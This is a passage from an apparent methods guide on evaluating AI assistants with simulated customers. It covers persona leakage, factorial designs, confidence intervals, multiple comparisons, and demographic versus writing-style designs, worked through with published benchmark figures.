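The design has all four cells, but the transcripts contain hardly any customers who are both precise and emotional. An evaluator who relied on the labels would wrongly conclude that preciseness adds 3 refunds on average and makes emotional customers easier to serve. The evaluator would also estimate the effect of emotion as 5 refunds instead of 8. Running more conversations would only make the wrong estimates look more certain.

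Leakage can also be the same in every cell. If the instruction to be aggressive always shortens messages, aggression is confounded with brevity.

The evaluator therefore has to measure every trait in every cell, including the traits that should stay the same. Some instructions also have more effect than others. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), prompts for openness and neuroticism clearly changed how models came across, while prompts for conscientiousness and agreeableness had less effect. The evaluator needs to repeat the checks whenever the model behind the simulated user changes. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) cites a study in which identical instructions led to signs of role-play in 0% to 19.4% of cases, depending on the model.

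### Does the persona change actions or only tone?

A simulated customer can sound impatient without acting impatient, for example by saying "I'm in a terrible rush" and then patiently answering nine questions. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personas affect what models do, using 2,460 tasks and 867 traits. In one example, the model receives a long profile of a person who is vegan and then has to order dinner. The task never mentions veganism, and a program checks whether the order contains any animal products. The tasks take place in a questionnaire, a chat, a website or a desktop application.

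Personas did change actions. Of the 20 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed the most tasks, at 84.7%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 82.9%, and the weakest model passed 50.5%. Earlier Gemini models, however, hardly responded to the style instructions in the study by Konnelly and colleagues. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but tone and actions need separate tests.

Models that passed a scenario in one setting often failed it in another. Huang and colleagues put six OpenAI models through 140 scenarios in all four settings. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 85.7% of the questionnaires, but it passed all four settings in only 37.9% of the scenarios. The best of the six, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 64.3%. Passing four tests is naturally harder than passing one, but the result is another reason to watch a simulated user act instead of interviewing it. Chat was the lowest-scoring setting for 15 of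 the 20 models. In chat, a conversation partner keeps tempting the persona to act out of character, much as an assistant might talk a customer out of a complaint.

Tasks that tested several traits at once, typically three, were harder for most models. GPT-6 Luna's pass rate was 74.4% with one trait and 45.7% with several. Three independent traits with a 74.4% chance each would all succeed only 41% of the time, so this drop isn't evidence that the traits interfered with each other. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate hardly dropped, from 83.6% to 80.6%, so the choice of model matters a lot for a design that combines traits.

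Choosing a vegan meal is quite different from returning a kettle, so evaluators need to identify the actions that matter in their own tasks. For an impatient customer, the most important action is probably leaving. In τ-bench, simulated customers end the conversation only once they have met their goal, so they can't leave out of impatience. Allowing them to leave may not be enough, though. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* describes a shopping simulator that was told to quit if overly annoyed but still behaved differently from real shoppers.

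### A practical order of checks

The tests may miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as a changed goal, a swapped writing style, or a willingness to approve broken work. Four published sets of tests each detected between zero and six of the faults. The set they designed in response detected all ten, though not with every measure. Cutting conversations short raised some of its realism scores, because the simulated users had been sending more messages than real people do.

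An evaluator can do the same on a small scale by swapping two personas' instructions while keeping their labels. If τ_b doesn't fall for a trait on which the personas differ, the test isn't measuring that trait. It then makes sense to start with the checks that need no real customers, using one fixed assistant and the same scenarios in every cell.

| Check | What to do | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
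| Task | Read a few transcripts from each cell | The customer changes the request, invents an order number or accepts a refund that never happened |
| Instructions | Count each habit that the persona specifies | "High" customers show no more of it than "low" ones, or nobody shows it at all |
| Leakage | Count all the other habits in every cell | A habit changes although its own instruction didn't |
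| Distinctness | Compare unlabelled transcripts from different scenarios | Two transcripts from one cell are no more alike than two from different cells |
| Actions | Record what customers disclose, what they refuse and when they leave | The impatient customer complains about the wait but never skips a question or leaves |
| Realism | Compare with real conversations about similar tasks, separately for each important group of customers | Message lengths or errors fall outside the real range, or all customers of one kind repeat the same phrases, as caricatures do |

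None of these checks has an accepted pass mark. A shop without real transcripts can still complete the first five, but it should describe its results as applying to simulated customers. After rewriting an instruction to fix one failure, the evaluator should repeat the checks from the first one, since the new wording may change a trait that was fine before.

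## Estimating differences between users from the scores

Even when simulated users talk as specified, the differences between their scores may be due to chance. The risk grows with the number of user types, because each type gets a smaller share of the conversations.

### Working through eight kinds of customer

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *ECom-Bench*, published a small factorial experiment that is easy to check by hand. A simulated customer of a shop for home appliances and furniture was calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague. The assistant was GPT-4o, so the scores are out of date, but the arithmetic is the same for any assistant. The table gives pass^1, the average percentage of attempts that succeeded:

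| | Patient, clear | Impatient, clear | Patient, vague | Impatient, vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 58.3 | 48.1 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Angry | 55.0 | 46.6 | 45.0 | 40.0 |

The four calm cells average 49.1 and the four angry ones 46.65, so the main effect of anger is −2.45 points. The same calculation, again using all eight cells, gives −5.9 for impatience and −8.25 for vagueness.

When scores are averaged over calm and angry customers, impatience lowers the score for clear customers from 56.65 to 47.35, a loss of 9.3 points. For vague customers, it lowers the score from 45.0 to 42.5, a loss of 2.5 points. The interaction between impatience and vagueness is the difference between these losses, 6.8 points. Perhaps vagueness had already spoiled many of the conversations that impatience would have spoiled.

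As with the kettle customers, changing one trait at a time would not have shown this. Making the calm, patient, clear customer angry lowers the score by 3.3 points, making them impatient lowers it by 10.2, and making them vague lowers it by 13.3. Subtracting all three drops predicts a score of 31.5 for the customer with all three traits, but the actual score was 40.0.

### What 20 tasks can support

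Wang and colleagues conclude that all three traits matter, and suggest a reason for each, such as that anger can lead the assistant to invent answers instead of looking them up. But they used only 20 of the benchmark's 53 tasks, and picked those 20 because personas strongly influenced the results. The effects on ordinary tasks are probably smaller.

Judging from the scores, each cell probably has three attempts per task, or 60 conversations, although no whole number of successes out of 60 rounds to 48.1%. If an assistant has a chance p of completing a task, the variance of a single attempt is p(1 − p), or p − p². Pass^1 estimates the average of p, and pass^2, the chance of succeeding twice, estimates the average of p². We can therefore estimate the noise variance from the published scores by subtracting pass^2 from pass^1. For the calm, patient, clear customer this is 0.583 − 0.400, or 0.183,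 and the average over all eight cells is 0.172.

A main effect compares 240 conversations with 240, so its standard error is √(0.172/240 + 0.172/240), or 3.8 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the margin for a 95% interval:

| Effect | Estimate, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | −2.45 | −9.9 to +5.0 |
| Impatience | −5.9 | −13.3 to +1.5 |
| Vagueness | −8.25 | −15.7 to −0.8 |
| Interaction of impatience and vagueness | +6.8 | −8.0 to +21.6 |

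Only the interval for vagueness excludes zero, and it barely does. The experiment doesn't show that anger makes any difference. The pass^3 score was slightly higher with angry customers (23.75%) than with calm ones (22.5%).

The interval for the interaction is twice as wide as the others because the interaction is one difference minus another, rather than the average of the two. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a main effect therefore takes four times as many conversations.

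These intervals also describe only the results of repeating the same 20 tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". A shop that wants to know how vague customers will fare with next month's problems needs to estimate generalized accuracy. That interval would be wider, since vagueness may matter more for some tasks than others, and calculating it requires the results for each task.

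### ProactBench's difficulty lines

With 24 styles and 16 assistants, a table of averages is hard to read, so Harfi and colleagues summarised ProactBench's results with a line for each assistant:

logit(p) = a + b × style difficulty

Here p is an assistant's pass rate with one style, and logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A pass rate of 50% has a logit of 0, and 20% has a logit of −1.39. "Style difficulty" is the average logit of all 16 assistants with that style, so a higher value means an easier style. The intercept a reflects the assistant's general ability, and the slope b measures how strongly its results follow the differences between styles. An assistant with a slope of 0 would do equally well with every style, while the results of one with a slope of 2 would vary twice as much between styles as the average assistant's.

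If the lines are parallel, every assistant finds the same styles hard to the same degree and the ranking doesn't depend on the style. Harfi and colleagues found the lines nearly parallel on most of their measures, with a standard deviation of at most 0.27 among the slopes. (Parallel lines on this scale don't imply equal losses in percentage points. A drop of one logit takes an assistant from 50% to 27%, but another from 10% to 4%.)

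Harfi and colleagues highlight GPT-5.5's results on one measure. After the user signals that the task is done, an assistant passes if it adds something useful that draws on an earlier detail. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, 37.2%, and a slope of 0.84, while four of its strongest rivals had slopes between 1.26 and 1.36. Harfi and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5's lead holds across easy and hard styles, and that its rivals do well mainly with the easy ones.

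A slope below 1 is low only relative to the other assistants in the test, because the slopes must average 1. Each slope is the covariance between an assistant's logits and the difficulty scores, divided by the variance of the difficulty scores. The average of these covariances is the covariance between the average logit and the difficulty scores. The average logit is the difficulty score, so this covariance equals the variance of the difficulty scores, and the average slope is 1. The 16 published slopes do average 1.00. GPT-5.5's slope could therefore change if Harfi and colleagues replaced some of the other assistants, even if GPT-5.5 gave the same replies.

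GPT-5.5 also wasn't unusually consistent across styles on the other measures. Its slope was 1.39 over the whole benchmark and 1.82 for the middle of the conversation, the steepest of all 16.

### Eight scored turns per style

The benchmark has 191 scored post-completion turns, or about eight for each of the 24 styles. If the true pass rate is 20%, the standard error of the pass rate for one style is √(0.2 × 0.8/8), or 14 percentage points. An assistant with this true pass rate for every style would typically pass none of the eight turns with its worst style and four with its best, a gap of 50 percentage points produced entirely by chance.

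Fitting a line through all 24 styles averages out some of this noise, but the slopes remain imprecise. GPT-5.5's slope has a standard error of about 0.18, based on the published fit (R² = 0.51). This gives an interval of roughly 0.48 to 1.20, so the slope could easily be average. The four rivals' slopes are at most about two standard errors higher, which is only weak evidence of a difference. Across the 16 assistants, noise of this size would account for roughly half of the variance in the slopes.

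The near-parallel lines are also weaker evidence than they look, because every assistant answered the same scored turns. If one style happened to get eight hard turns, every assistant's pass rate for that style would fall, just as it would if the style itself were hard. Someone could test this by shuffling the style labels among the dialogues in the released data and refitting the lines. If the new lines looked much like the originals, the pattern would have little to do with style.

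#### Assistants that almost never pass

The logit of a zero pass rate is minus infinity. To avoid this, Harfi and colleagues add half a pass and half a failure to each count. With k passes in n turns, the smoothed logit is

log((k + 0.5)/(n − k + 0.5))

When an assistant has no passes, this value depends only on the number of turns. A style with three turns gets −1.95 and one with 13 gets −3.30, so the second appears much harder even though the assistant failed every turn with both. Llama-3.2-8B passed only 1.0% of the post-completion turns, or two in total, and had no passes with at least 22 of the styles. Yet it has a slope of 0.52 and an R² of 0.49, as if its results followed the difficulty of the styles. The number of turns probably explains much of this fit. It also affects the difficulty scores, because the average that defines them includes Llama-3.2-8B and three other assistants that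 passed about 5% or less.

As Harfi and colleagues also point out, a shallow slope can mean that an assistant handles all users well or that it fails nearly all of them. An evaluator should check the pass counts before interpreting the slope, and exclude assistants with pass rates close to 0 or 100% when defining difficulty. For a count of zero, the evaluator should also use an interval designed for small samples. The usual formula gives a margin of zero, but passing none of eight turns is compatible with a true rate as high as 37%.

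### Matched tasks and sample size

The cheapest way to improve precision is to give all the users the same tasks and compare their results task by task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for comparing two models, and the same formula works for two users:

variance of the difference = variance of A's average + variance of B's average − 2 × their covariance

If the same tasks tend to be easy or hard for both users, their results have a positive covariance, and the estimated difference between them is more precise. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.3 between the users' results, giving both users the same tasks removes 30% of the variance of that difference without requiring more data.

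This also gives a rough sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d between two users, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks needed is about

n = 7.84 × 2p(1 − p)(1 − r)/d²

where p is the success rate and r is the correlation between the two users' results. At a success rate of 50%, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 390 tasks per user if the users have different tasks, and 275 if they share tasks with a correlation of 0.3. Halving the difference to 5 points quadruples the number, to about 1,100. Many benchmarks don't have that many tasks.

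#### Can repeated runs replace tasks?

An evaluator with 50 tasks can run each one several times, but this reduces only the noise. The benefit depends on the intraclass correlation, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines as the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between tasks. If this share is c, unlimited repeats reduce the variance of an average score by at most a fraction 1 − c. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 for programming tasks, so the greatest possible reduction ranges from 41% down to 5%.

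Conversations may be noisier. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice assistants, found more variance between repeats of a scenario than between scenarios on all nine measures. ECom-Bench's figures imply a correlation of only about 0.3. Repeats are also more useful when comparing users on matched tasks, because the matching cancels out each task's general difficulty.

Repeated runs of one task aren't independent, so 50 tasks with four runs each can't count as 200 tasks. The evaluator should average each task's four runs and calculate the standard error from the 50 averages. Ignoring this kind of grouping can make the standard error far too small. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

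Each repeat also has to be a new response from the judge model. When Anand sent the same request to a judge model several times, 99.8% of the repeats were initially identical copies because the service had stored the first answer. An evaluator who missed this would have concluded that there was no noise.

### Using all the cells at once

Estimating each of the 24 styles separately wastes information, because many styles share a trait. About half of ProactBench's dialogues have a questioning user. At a 20% pass rate, the difference between that half and the rest has a standard error of about 6 points, compared with 20 points for the difference between two single styles. A model of a few traits can therefore produce useful estimates when those for individual styles are too imprecise to be useful, but only for traits that the grid of styles allows the evaluator to separate.

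A mixed-effects model does this while also accounting for differences between tasks. It has the same terms as the earlier breakdown of a score, usually on the logit scale when each result is a pass or a fail. The evaluator estimates a separate effect, called a fixed effect, for each assistant and trait. Tasks get random effects, so the model treats them as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much they vary. For ProactBench, the model could include an effect for each scored turn, so that the difficulty of a turn would be less likely to be mistaken for the difficulty of a style. It would also use the numbers of passes and failures directly, without adding halves to them.

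Styles can have random effects as well. The model then moves an uncertain result towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. Suppose an assistant passes 20% of turns overall but none of the eight with one style. If true pass rates vary between styles with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the standard error for this style is 14 points, the estimate moves from zero to about 13%, two-thirds of the way to the average. This is usually closer to the true rate than zero is.

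NIST tested mixed-effects models on the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, and found that the mixed-effects models measured uncertainty more efficiently than simple averages. They also require more assumptions, for instance about how task difficulty is distributed. If a mixed-effects model and the simple averages give different results about which users fare worst, the evaluator should find out why before publishing either result.

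### Deciding where to spend the budget

Generalizability theory comes from educational testing, where scores depend on the examiner and the questions as well as on the student. It uses a pilot to estimate how much each source contributes to the variance in scores, and then predicts how precise other designs would be. With users in the place of Anand's judges, the error variance for comparing assistants is

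V(assistant×task)/t + V(assistant×user)/u + V(assistant×task×user)/(t × u) + V(noise)/(t × u × r)

for t tasks, u users and r runs of each combination. The smallest difference between two assistants that would be statistically significant is 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). Suppose a pilot puts the four variances at 200, 9, 200 and 1,500 squared points. These are the predictions for five designs:

| Users | Tasks | Runs | Conversations per assistant | Smallest significant difference, in points |
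|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 4 | 200 | 13.7 |
| 1 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 11.9 |
| 4 | 50 | 1 | 200 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 800 | 1 | 800 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 200 | 1 | 800 | 6.4 |

With 200 conversations, the choice of design has a modest effect. With 800, spreading them over four users is clearly better than using one, because extra tasks do not reduce the assistant×user term. With a single user, the threshold would not fall below 8.3 points even with unlimited tasks. These thresholds are also optimistic, since an evaluator would miss a true difference of exactly that size half of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference must be about 1.4 times the threshold.

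*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows how much such planning can help. In a safety benchmark, most of the variance came from the judge models that scored the answers, and very little from the wording of the prompt. Using three judges and three prompts cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the original design. Running every combination with eight repeats cost 120 times as much and reduced the standard error by only another 5%.

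The choice of judge can also affect results in tests with varied users. On a sample of 50 dialogues, GPT-5.5 led the runner-up by 25.5 points on ProactBench's post-completion score with the original judge, a model from the same company as GPT-5.5. The lead was 8.2 and 5.0 points with judges from two other companies. Testing more users or tasks with only the original judge would not have revealed this difference.

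A pilot with few users gives a poor estimate of how much users vary. In a simulated example by Kishore, the estimated variance between three models was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. An evaluator who deliberately chose four kinds of customer should therefore report the results for those four and not claim to have measured how much customers vary in general.

### Many comparisons and the largest gap

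The 24 styles form 276 pairs. If an assistant served all of them equally well, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about 14 "significant" differences. Holm's method guards against these false positives with stricter thresholds. With m tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/m, the next smallest below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. Even ECom-Bench's largest main effect, vagueness, isn't significant under this method, because its p-value is about 0.03 and the threshold with three main effects is 0.017.

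The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of reported findings that are false, which suits a search for problems to investigate further. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can apply either correction, and does so across all the comparisons, not just those the analyst wants to report. Specifying a few comparisons in advance is better still, because correcting for fewer comparisons loses much less statistical power.

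Reporting only the gap between the best-served and worst-served users is risky for a related reason. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that noise makes this gap too large on average, and that the same is true of other common measures of how much groups differ. The more groups there are and the smaller they are, the greater the exaggeration tends to be. For the variance between groups there is a simple correction:

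true variance ≈ observed variance − average squared standard error

ECom-Bench's eight scores have a variance of 35.4 squared points, of which noise accounts for 28.6. Removing the noise reduces the standard deviation between customers from 6.0 points to 2.6. The best and worst scores are 18.3 points apart, which is not much more than the gap of about 15 points that noise would produce on average if all eight customers were equally easy.

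The usual bootstrap doesn't solve the problem either. It draws new samples from the data and recalculates the result each time, but the resampling adds a second layer of noise. In simulations by Lum and colleagues with 100 equally well-served groups, the bootstrap's 95% intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even when each recalculation used the correction above. Subtracting the extra noise as well raised the share of intervals containing zero to more than 99%.

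An ordinary interval is enough when the two kinds of user being compared were chosen in advance. In PersonaChatBench's finance tasks, sceptical and contrarian clients often challenged the assistant's advice. Deng and colleagues checked how much of the content that had earned credit was missing from the final recommendation. The loss was 9.0 percentage points larger with these clients than with the other shared personas, with an interval of 6.3 to 12.4, so the effect is unlikely to be trivial. Readers can't conclude the same about the benchmark's largest gaps, because those were picked from hundreds of comparisons.

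### Small groups of people

Demographic groups have the same problem as communication styles, but recruiting another person costs much more than running another simulated conversation. In the shop study by Seshadri and colleagues, the 22 older AAVE speakers attempted four tasks each, for a total of 88 conversations. Their success rate of 33.4% has a margin of error of about 10 points if the conversations are independent, or about 12 if results from the same person have a correlation of 0.2.

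Comparisons between finer groups quickly become unusable. With ten people in each of the 48 combinations of sex, age, ethnicity and education counted earlier, and four tasks per person, the highest and lowest group scores would differ by about 35 points even if the assistant served everyone equally well. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for this kind of analysis, selects the most "interesting" subgroups to display by the size of the gap and its p-value. This is a reasonable way to find groups worth studying, but the evaluator needs new data to confirm that those groups get worse service.

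Analysts often drop the smallest groups or merge them into "other", which hides results for the people most likely to be overlooked. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) instead estimates all the groups together, so the results for all older people and all AAVE speakers help estimate the result for older AAVE speakers. It reports reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) recommends models that can handle several results from the same speaker.

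A model that uses data from other groups to estimate one group's score may understate a problem unique to that group. If the assistant fails older AAVE speakers for a reason that affects neither older people nor AAVE speakers in general, the estimate will move towards the milder results of the larger groups. The evaluator should publish the group's own result and its interval next to the model's estimate. When the two differ enough to affect a decision, the only real remedy is to recruit more people from that group.

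## Choosing between demographic and style designs, or combining them

The choice of design depends on whether the evaluator needs to know which demographic groups an assistant serves worse or which communication styles it handles worse, and on how closely group and style are related in real people. A demographic comparison can show that one group is served worse without showing why, while a style comparison can show that vague customers are served worse than clear ones without showing who the vague customers are.

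### Three routes from group to outcome

Belonging to a group can affect the service a customer gets through language, cues or content.

The language route is the effect of how people write. If customers from one region describe a faulty kettle with an idiom that the assistant misreads, they get worse service even if the assistant doesn't know where they live. On the cue route, the assistant reacts to a demographic cue, such as a name or a stated age. The content route is the effect of what people know and ask for. A customer who has never shopped online may not know where to find an order number, and one group may bring more warranty disputes and fewer simple refund requests than another.

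| Test | Language | Cue | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers with their own requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recruited people with the same tasks, in their own words | Yes | If their writing or account reveals the group | What they know, but not what they ask for |
| One fixed message under different names | No | Yes | No |
| Simulated users with different styles and the same facts | Yes | Only if a style hints at a group | No |

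The first two tests measure the combined effect of several routes, so they can't show how much each one contributes. The table leaves out demographic personas because a simulated user told to play a 64-year-old may change its wording, its knowledge, both or neither.

### Testing wording and names together

One experiment can separate the language and cue routes by varying both. Van Koevering and Field (2026) did this for gender in *It's How You Ask*. They took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 write two versions of each. One version used hedges, tag questions such as "isn't it?", words like "we" and "together", and adjectives such as "lovely", all of which linguists have found more often in women's language. The other was direct and used "I". In a further experiment, they crossed the two versions with an instruction to sign off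 with a common man's or woman's name.

The wording associated with women led to plainer and less formal documents. The names had no significant effect on any measure of complexity and didn't change the effect of the wording, so a test that varied only the name would have missed the difference that wording made.

However, we can infer little about women in general from the size of the wording effect, because the rewriting added several features such as hedges and tag questions to the same request. In a large collection of real requests, about 5% contained a hedge and fewer than 1% a tag question. A plainer email also isn't necessarily worse, and some rewrites changed what the user was asking for. For example, "Let's compose an email together" is a request for a draft to work on, while "Compose an email" is a request for a finished one.

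Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use wording as a proxy for gender. Their analysis of a small Llama model only weakly supports this. A simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to identify the version of the wording with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7% accuracy, but the two signals seemed largely independent. The simpler explanation is that the model responds to the wording itself.

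Results for race are similar. Tonneau and colleagues measured how much each cue shifted a model's answers from those it gave without a cue. The shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, while the shifts for a single group correlated at about 0.66 across different types of cue. The type of cue therefore mattered more than the group it indicated.

Some benchmarks nevertheless use style as a stand-in for demographic group. *StabilityBench* (2026) varies conversational style and linguistic complexity as "socio-demographic proxy features", with the caveat that these don't reflect intrinsic properties of gender or class. If an assistant does worse with one of these styles, the evaluator learns something about the effect of users' language. To draw conclusions about women or poorer users, the evaluator would also need to know how many of them write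 that way.

### A 30-point gap and a 9-point gap

Suppose an assistant completes 90% of refunds for customers who write clearly and 60% for those who write vaguely, regardless of group. In group A, 80% of customers write clearly, and in group B, 50% do.

| | Clear customers | Vague customers | Share who are clear | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 | 60 | 80% | 84 |
| Group B | 90 | 60 | 50% | 75 |

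The gap between the groups is the difference in the share of clear writers multiplied by the effect of clarity:

(0.8 − 0.5) × (90 − 60) = 9

With a style design, an evaluator would find the 30-point effect and know that vagueness causes it, because nothing else changed. But the results would be 90 and 60 whether the vague customers were all in group B or spread evenly across the population. With a demographic design, the evaluator would find the 9-point gap but could not tell that it comes from vagueness.

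An analyst with data on both group and style might adjust for style by comparing clear customers with clear ones and vague with vague. The gap between the groups is then zero, so the analyst can accurately report that the assistant treats members of both groups alike when they write alike. But the groups still don't get equal service, since 25 of every 100 customers in group B leave without a refund, compared with 16 in group A. The unadjusted gap shows who is losing out and is the starting point for a claim of indirect discrimination. The adjusted gap helps to explain it, so a report should include both.

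Now suppose the assistant also completes 4 fewer refunds per 100 for group B customers of either style. Group B's average falls to 71 and the gap grows to 13. Adjusting for style leaves a gap of 4, which might be a reaction to a cue, a difference in what customers know, or an unmeasured writing habit. The gap divides cleanly into 9 due to style and 4 that style doesn't explain only because the penalty is the same for clear and vague customers. If the penalty fell mainly on vague customers, the size of each part would depend on which group's mix of styles the analyst used.

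With both sets of numbers, a company can also predict the effect of a fix. In the original example, raising the score for vague customers from 60 to 80 would raise the group averages to 88 and 85, cutting the gap from 9 points to 3.

In a real study, the analyst should judge clarity from each customer's first message, because later messages depend partly on the assistant. A confusing question from the assistant can make a clear customer sound vague.

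### How well do groups predict style?

*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) argues for using demographic attributes such as gender, age and education to generate users with varied styles, calling these attributes "well-established determinants" of how people write. Groups do differ in how they write, but the differences are small for gender, the attribute researchers have studied most.

In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Gender Variations in Adults' Language Use*, Leaper and Ayres (2007) combined decades of studies of people talking. Men talked more than women by 0.14 standard deviations and used slightly more assertive speech (0.09), such as giving instructions or disagreeing. Women used slightly more affiliative speech (0.12), such as showing support or agreeing. Some of these differences grew in particular settings, and some reversed. Leaper and Ayres note that the activity may be responsible,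 because both men and women tend to speak assertively when a task has a practical goal.

The finding on talkativeness has since reversed. Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues (2025), in *Are women really (not) more talkative than men?*, pooled data from 2,197 people who wore recorders that sampled short parts of their day. They estimated that women spoke about 1,073 more words a day than men, a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. The difference was 0.32 standard deviations in early and middle adulthood, but among older adults, men were estimated to speak more. Individuals ranged from under 100 words a day to over 120,000. If word counts are normally distributed, a difference of 0.13 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen woman talks more than a randomly chosen man about 54% of the time.

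Written language shows differences of similar size. Park, Yaden and colleagues (2016), in *Women are Warmer but No Less Assertive than Men*, sorted the words of 52,401 Facebook users into 1,281 topics. The average difference between men and women was 0.12 standard deviations, and only five topics had a difference of at least 0.5. Contrary to the earlier review, the language women used more was slightly more assertive than the language men used more. An evaluator who gave simulated men an assertive style and simulated women a gentle one would exaggerate a difference whose direction isn't settled.

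A gap as large as 84 versus 75 would require a much bigger difference between groups than these figures. For 80% of one group and 50% of another to write clearly, the groups would have to differ in clarity by about 0.84 standard deviations. If they differed by 0.12 and 65% of people overall wrote clearly, the shares would be about 67% and 63%, and a 30-point effect of clarity would produce a gap of only 1.3 points. Small differences in several habits could add up to more than that, but no single one is likely to produce a large gap between men and women.

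#### Why can a computer guess an author's gender?

A computer can often identify an author's gender by combining many such small differences across a large amount of text. *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, a 2013 analysis of about 75,000 Facebook users, reports an accuracy of 91.9%, but the average user had written over 4,000 words, and the program could combine thousands of weak clues. With two groups of equal size, a single clue that differs by 0.12 standard deviations identifies the right group about 52% of the time. Roughly 540 independent clues of that strength would be enough for 92%. A 20-word refund request contains very few of them.

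Requests to assistants fit this pattern. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues, 2026) collected real programming conversations from 15 men and 13 women. The women used more personal pronouns and more modal verbs such as "can", but both groups preferred indirect requests. A language model trained to predict the author's gender from a prompt was right about 60% of the time.

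In a separate experiment, Janzen and colleagues gave men and women the same two programming tasks and let them use an assistant of their choice. They found no significant difference in how often the resulting code worked. But with only 97 submissions per task, the margin of error could be as large as 20 points, so they could have missed a gap like the one between dialects in the shop study.

#### Age and subject matter

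Age affects what people write about at least as visibly as how they write. In the 2013 Facebook data, slang and emoticons were most typical of the youngest users, and the typical subjects moved with age from school to college, work and family. If older and younger customers bring their own requests to an evaluation, a gap in results between them may therefore come from the subjects of those requests and have nothing to do with style. *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* provides little evidence about people over 60, because its sample contained few older users and nobody over 65.

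### When language defines the group

Gender is a weak predictor of style, but some groups, such as dialect speakers and people writing in a second language, differ in their language almost by definition. The effect of users' language on the assistant's responses matters most for these groups.

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) studies non-native English. The researchers used a language model to translate real Chinese requests, mostly for help with writing, into English at specified levels of skill. The levels ran from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent) on five dimensions: content, organization, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. This produced 190,911 English requests. In one low-level version, a user writes, "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate", and asks for a reply to the friend's email.

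The researchers gave 5,000 of these requests to 34 open models, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The scoring model also had a good translation of the original request, so it could judge whether an answer met the user's need. The researchers dropped organization from the main analysis because it overlapped too much with the other dimensions. On each of the remaining four, one extra level was associated with a score 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. A model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. If the four effects add up, one extra level on all of them would be associated with a score 0.26 to 0.46 points higher, a larger difference than the one for a tenfold increase in model size.

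The assistants received only the text of the request, with no name or nationality, so the result is evidence for the language route. They rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but in a further test with three models, requests with poor organization or limited vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weaknesses. People who ask for help because their English is limited may therefore get weaker answers.

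"Content" is doubtful evidence here because it measures how relevant and well developed the ideas in a request are. A translation with poor content may leave out something the assistant needs, and that effect belongs to the content route. Human readers gave 100 translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, so most of it survived. Mechanics is a cleaner test, and it had one of the larger effects. The grammar result is less reliable, because better grammar went with slightly worse answers when Zhou and colleagues compared requests with similar meanings.

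No learner of English wrote any of these requests, and the study covers only the first answer. It also can't measure the size of the gap between native and non-native speakers, because that depends on how many people in each group write at each level, as in the example with groups A and B.

### A persona with a group, a style and a mood

One way to combine the designs is to give each simulated user both a demographic description and a style. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from PayPal that gives each user 23 attributes. Six are labelled demographic: country or region, age, contact channel, device, command of English and available time. Twelve are behavioural traits, such as patience, assertiveness and digital literacy. Five are emotional states, such as frustration and trust.

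A program draws each demographic attribute separately. For the traits, it starts with one of eight profiles, such as "tech-savvy" or "error-prone", that gives every trait a value between 0 and 1. It adds a small random amount to each value and converts the result to low, medium or high. Each level adds an instruction to the simulated user's prompt, such as "Passive, apologetic, asks permission, hesitant" for low assertiveness. The emotional states depend on the situation. For example, a dispute raises frustration by 0.25 and lowers trust by 0.20. A separate setting controls how the user phrases the first request, from simple ("Dispute this charge") to vague ("something's not right with my account").

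Khedar and colleagues report the percentage of conversations in which the assistant achieved the user's goal. The last two columns give the differences:

| First request | Tech-savvy | Budget-conscious | Error-prone | Tech-savvy minus budget-conscious | Tech-savvy minus error-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 72.1 | 58.4 | 61.2 | 13.7 | 10.9 |
| Medium | 68.3 | 53.7 | 56.8 | 14.6 | 11.5 |
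| Complex | 61.5 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 14.3 | 12.6 |
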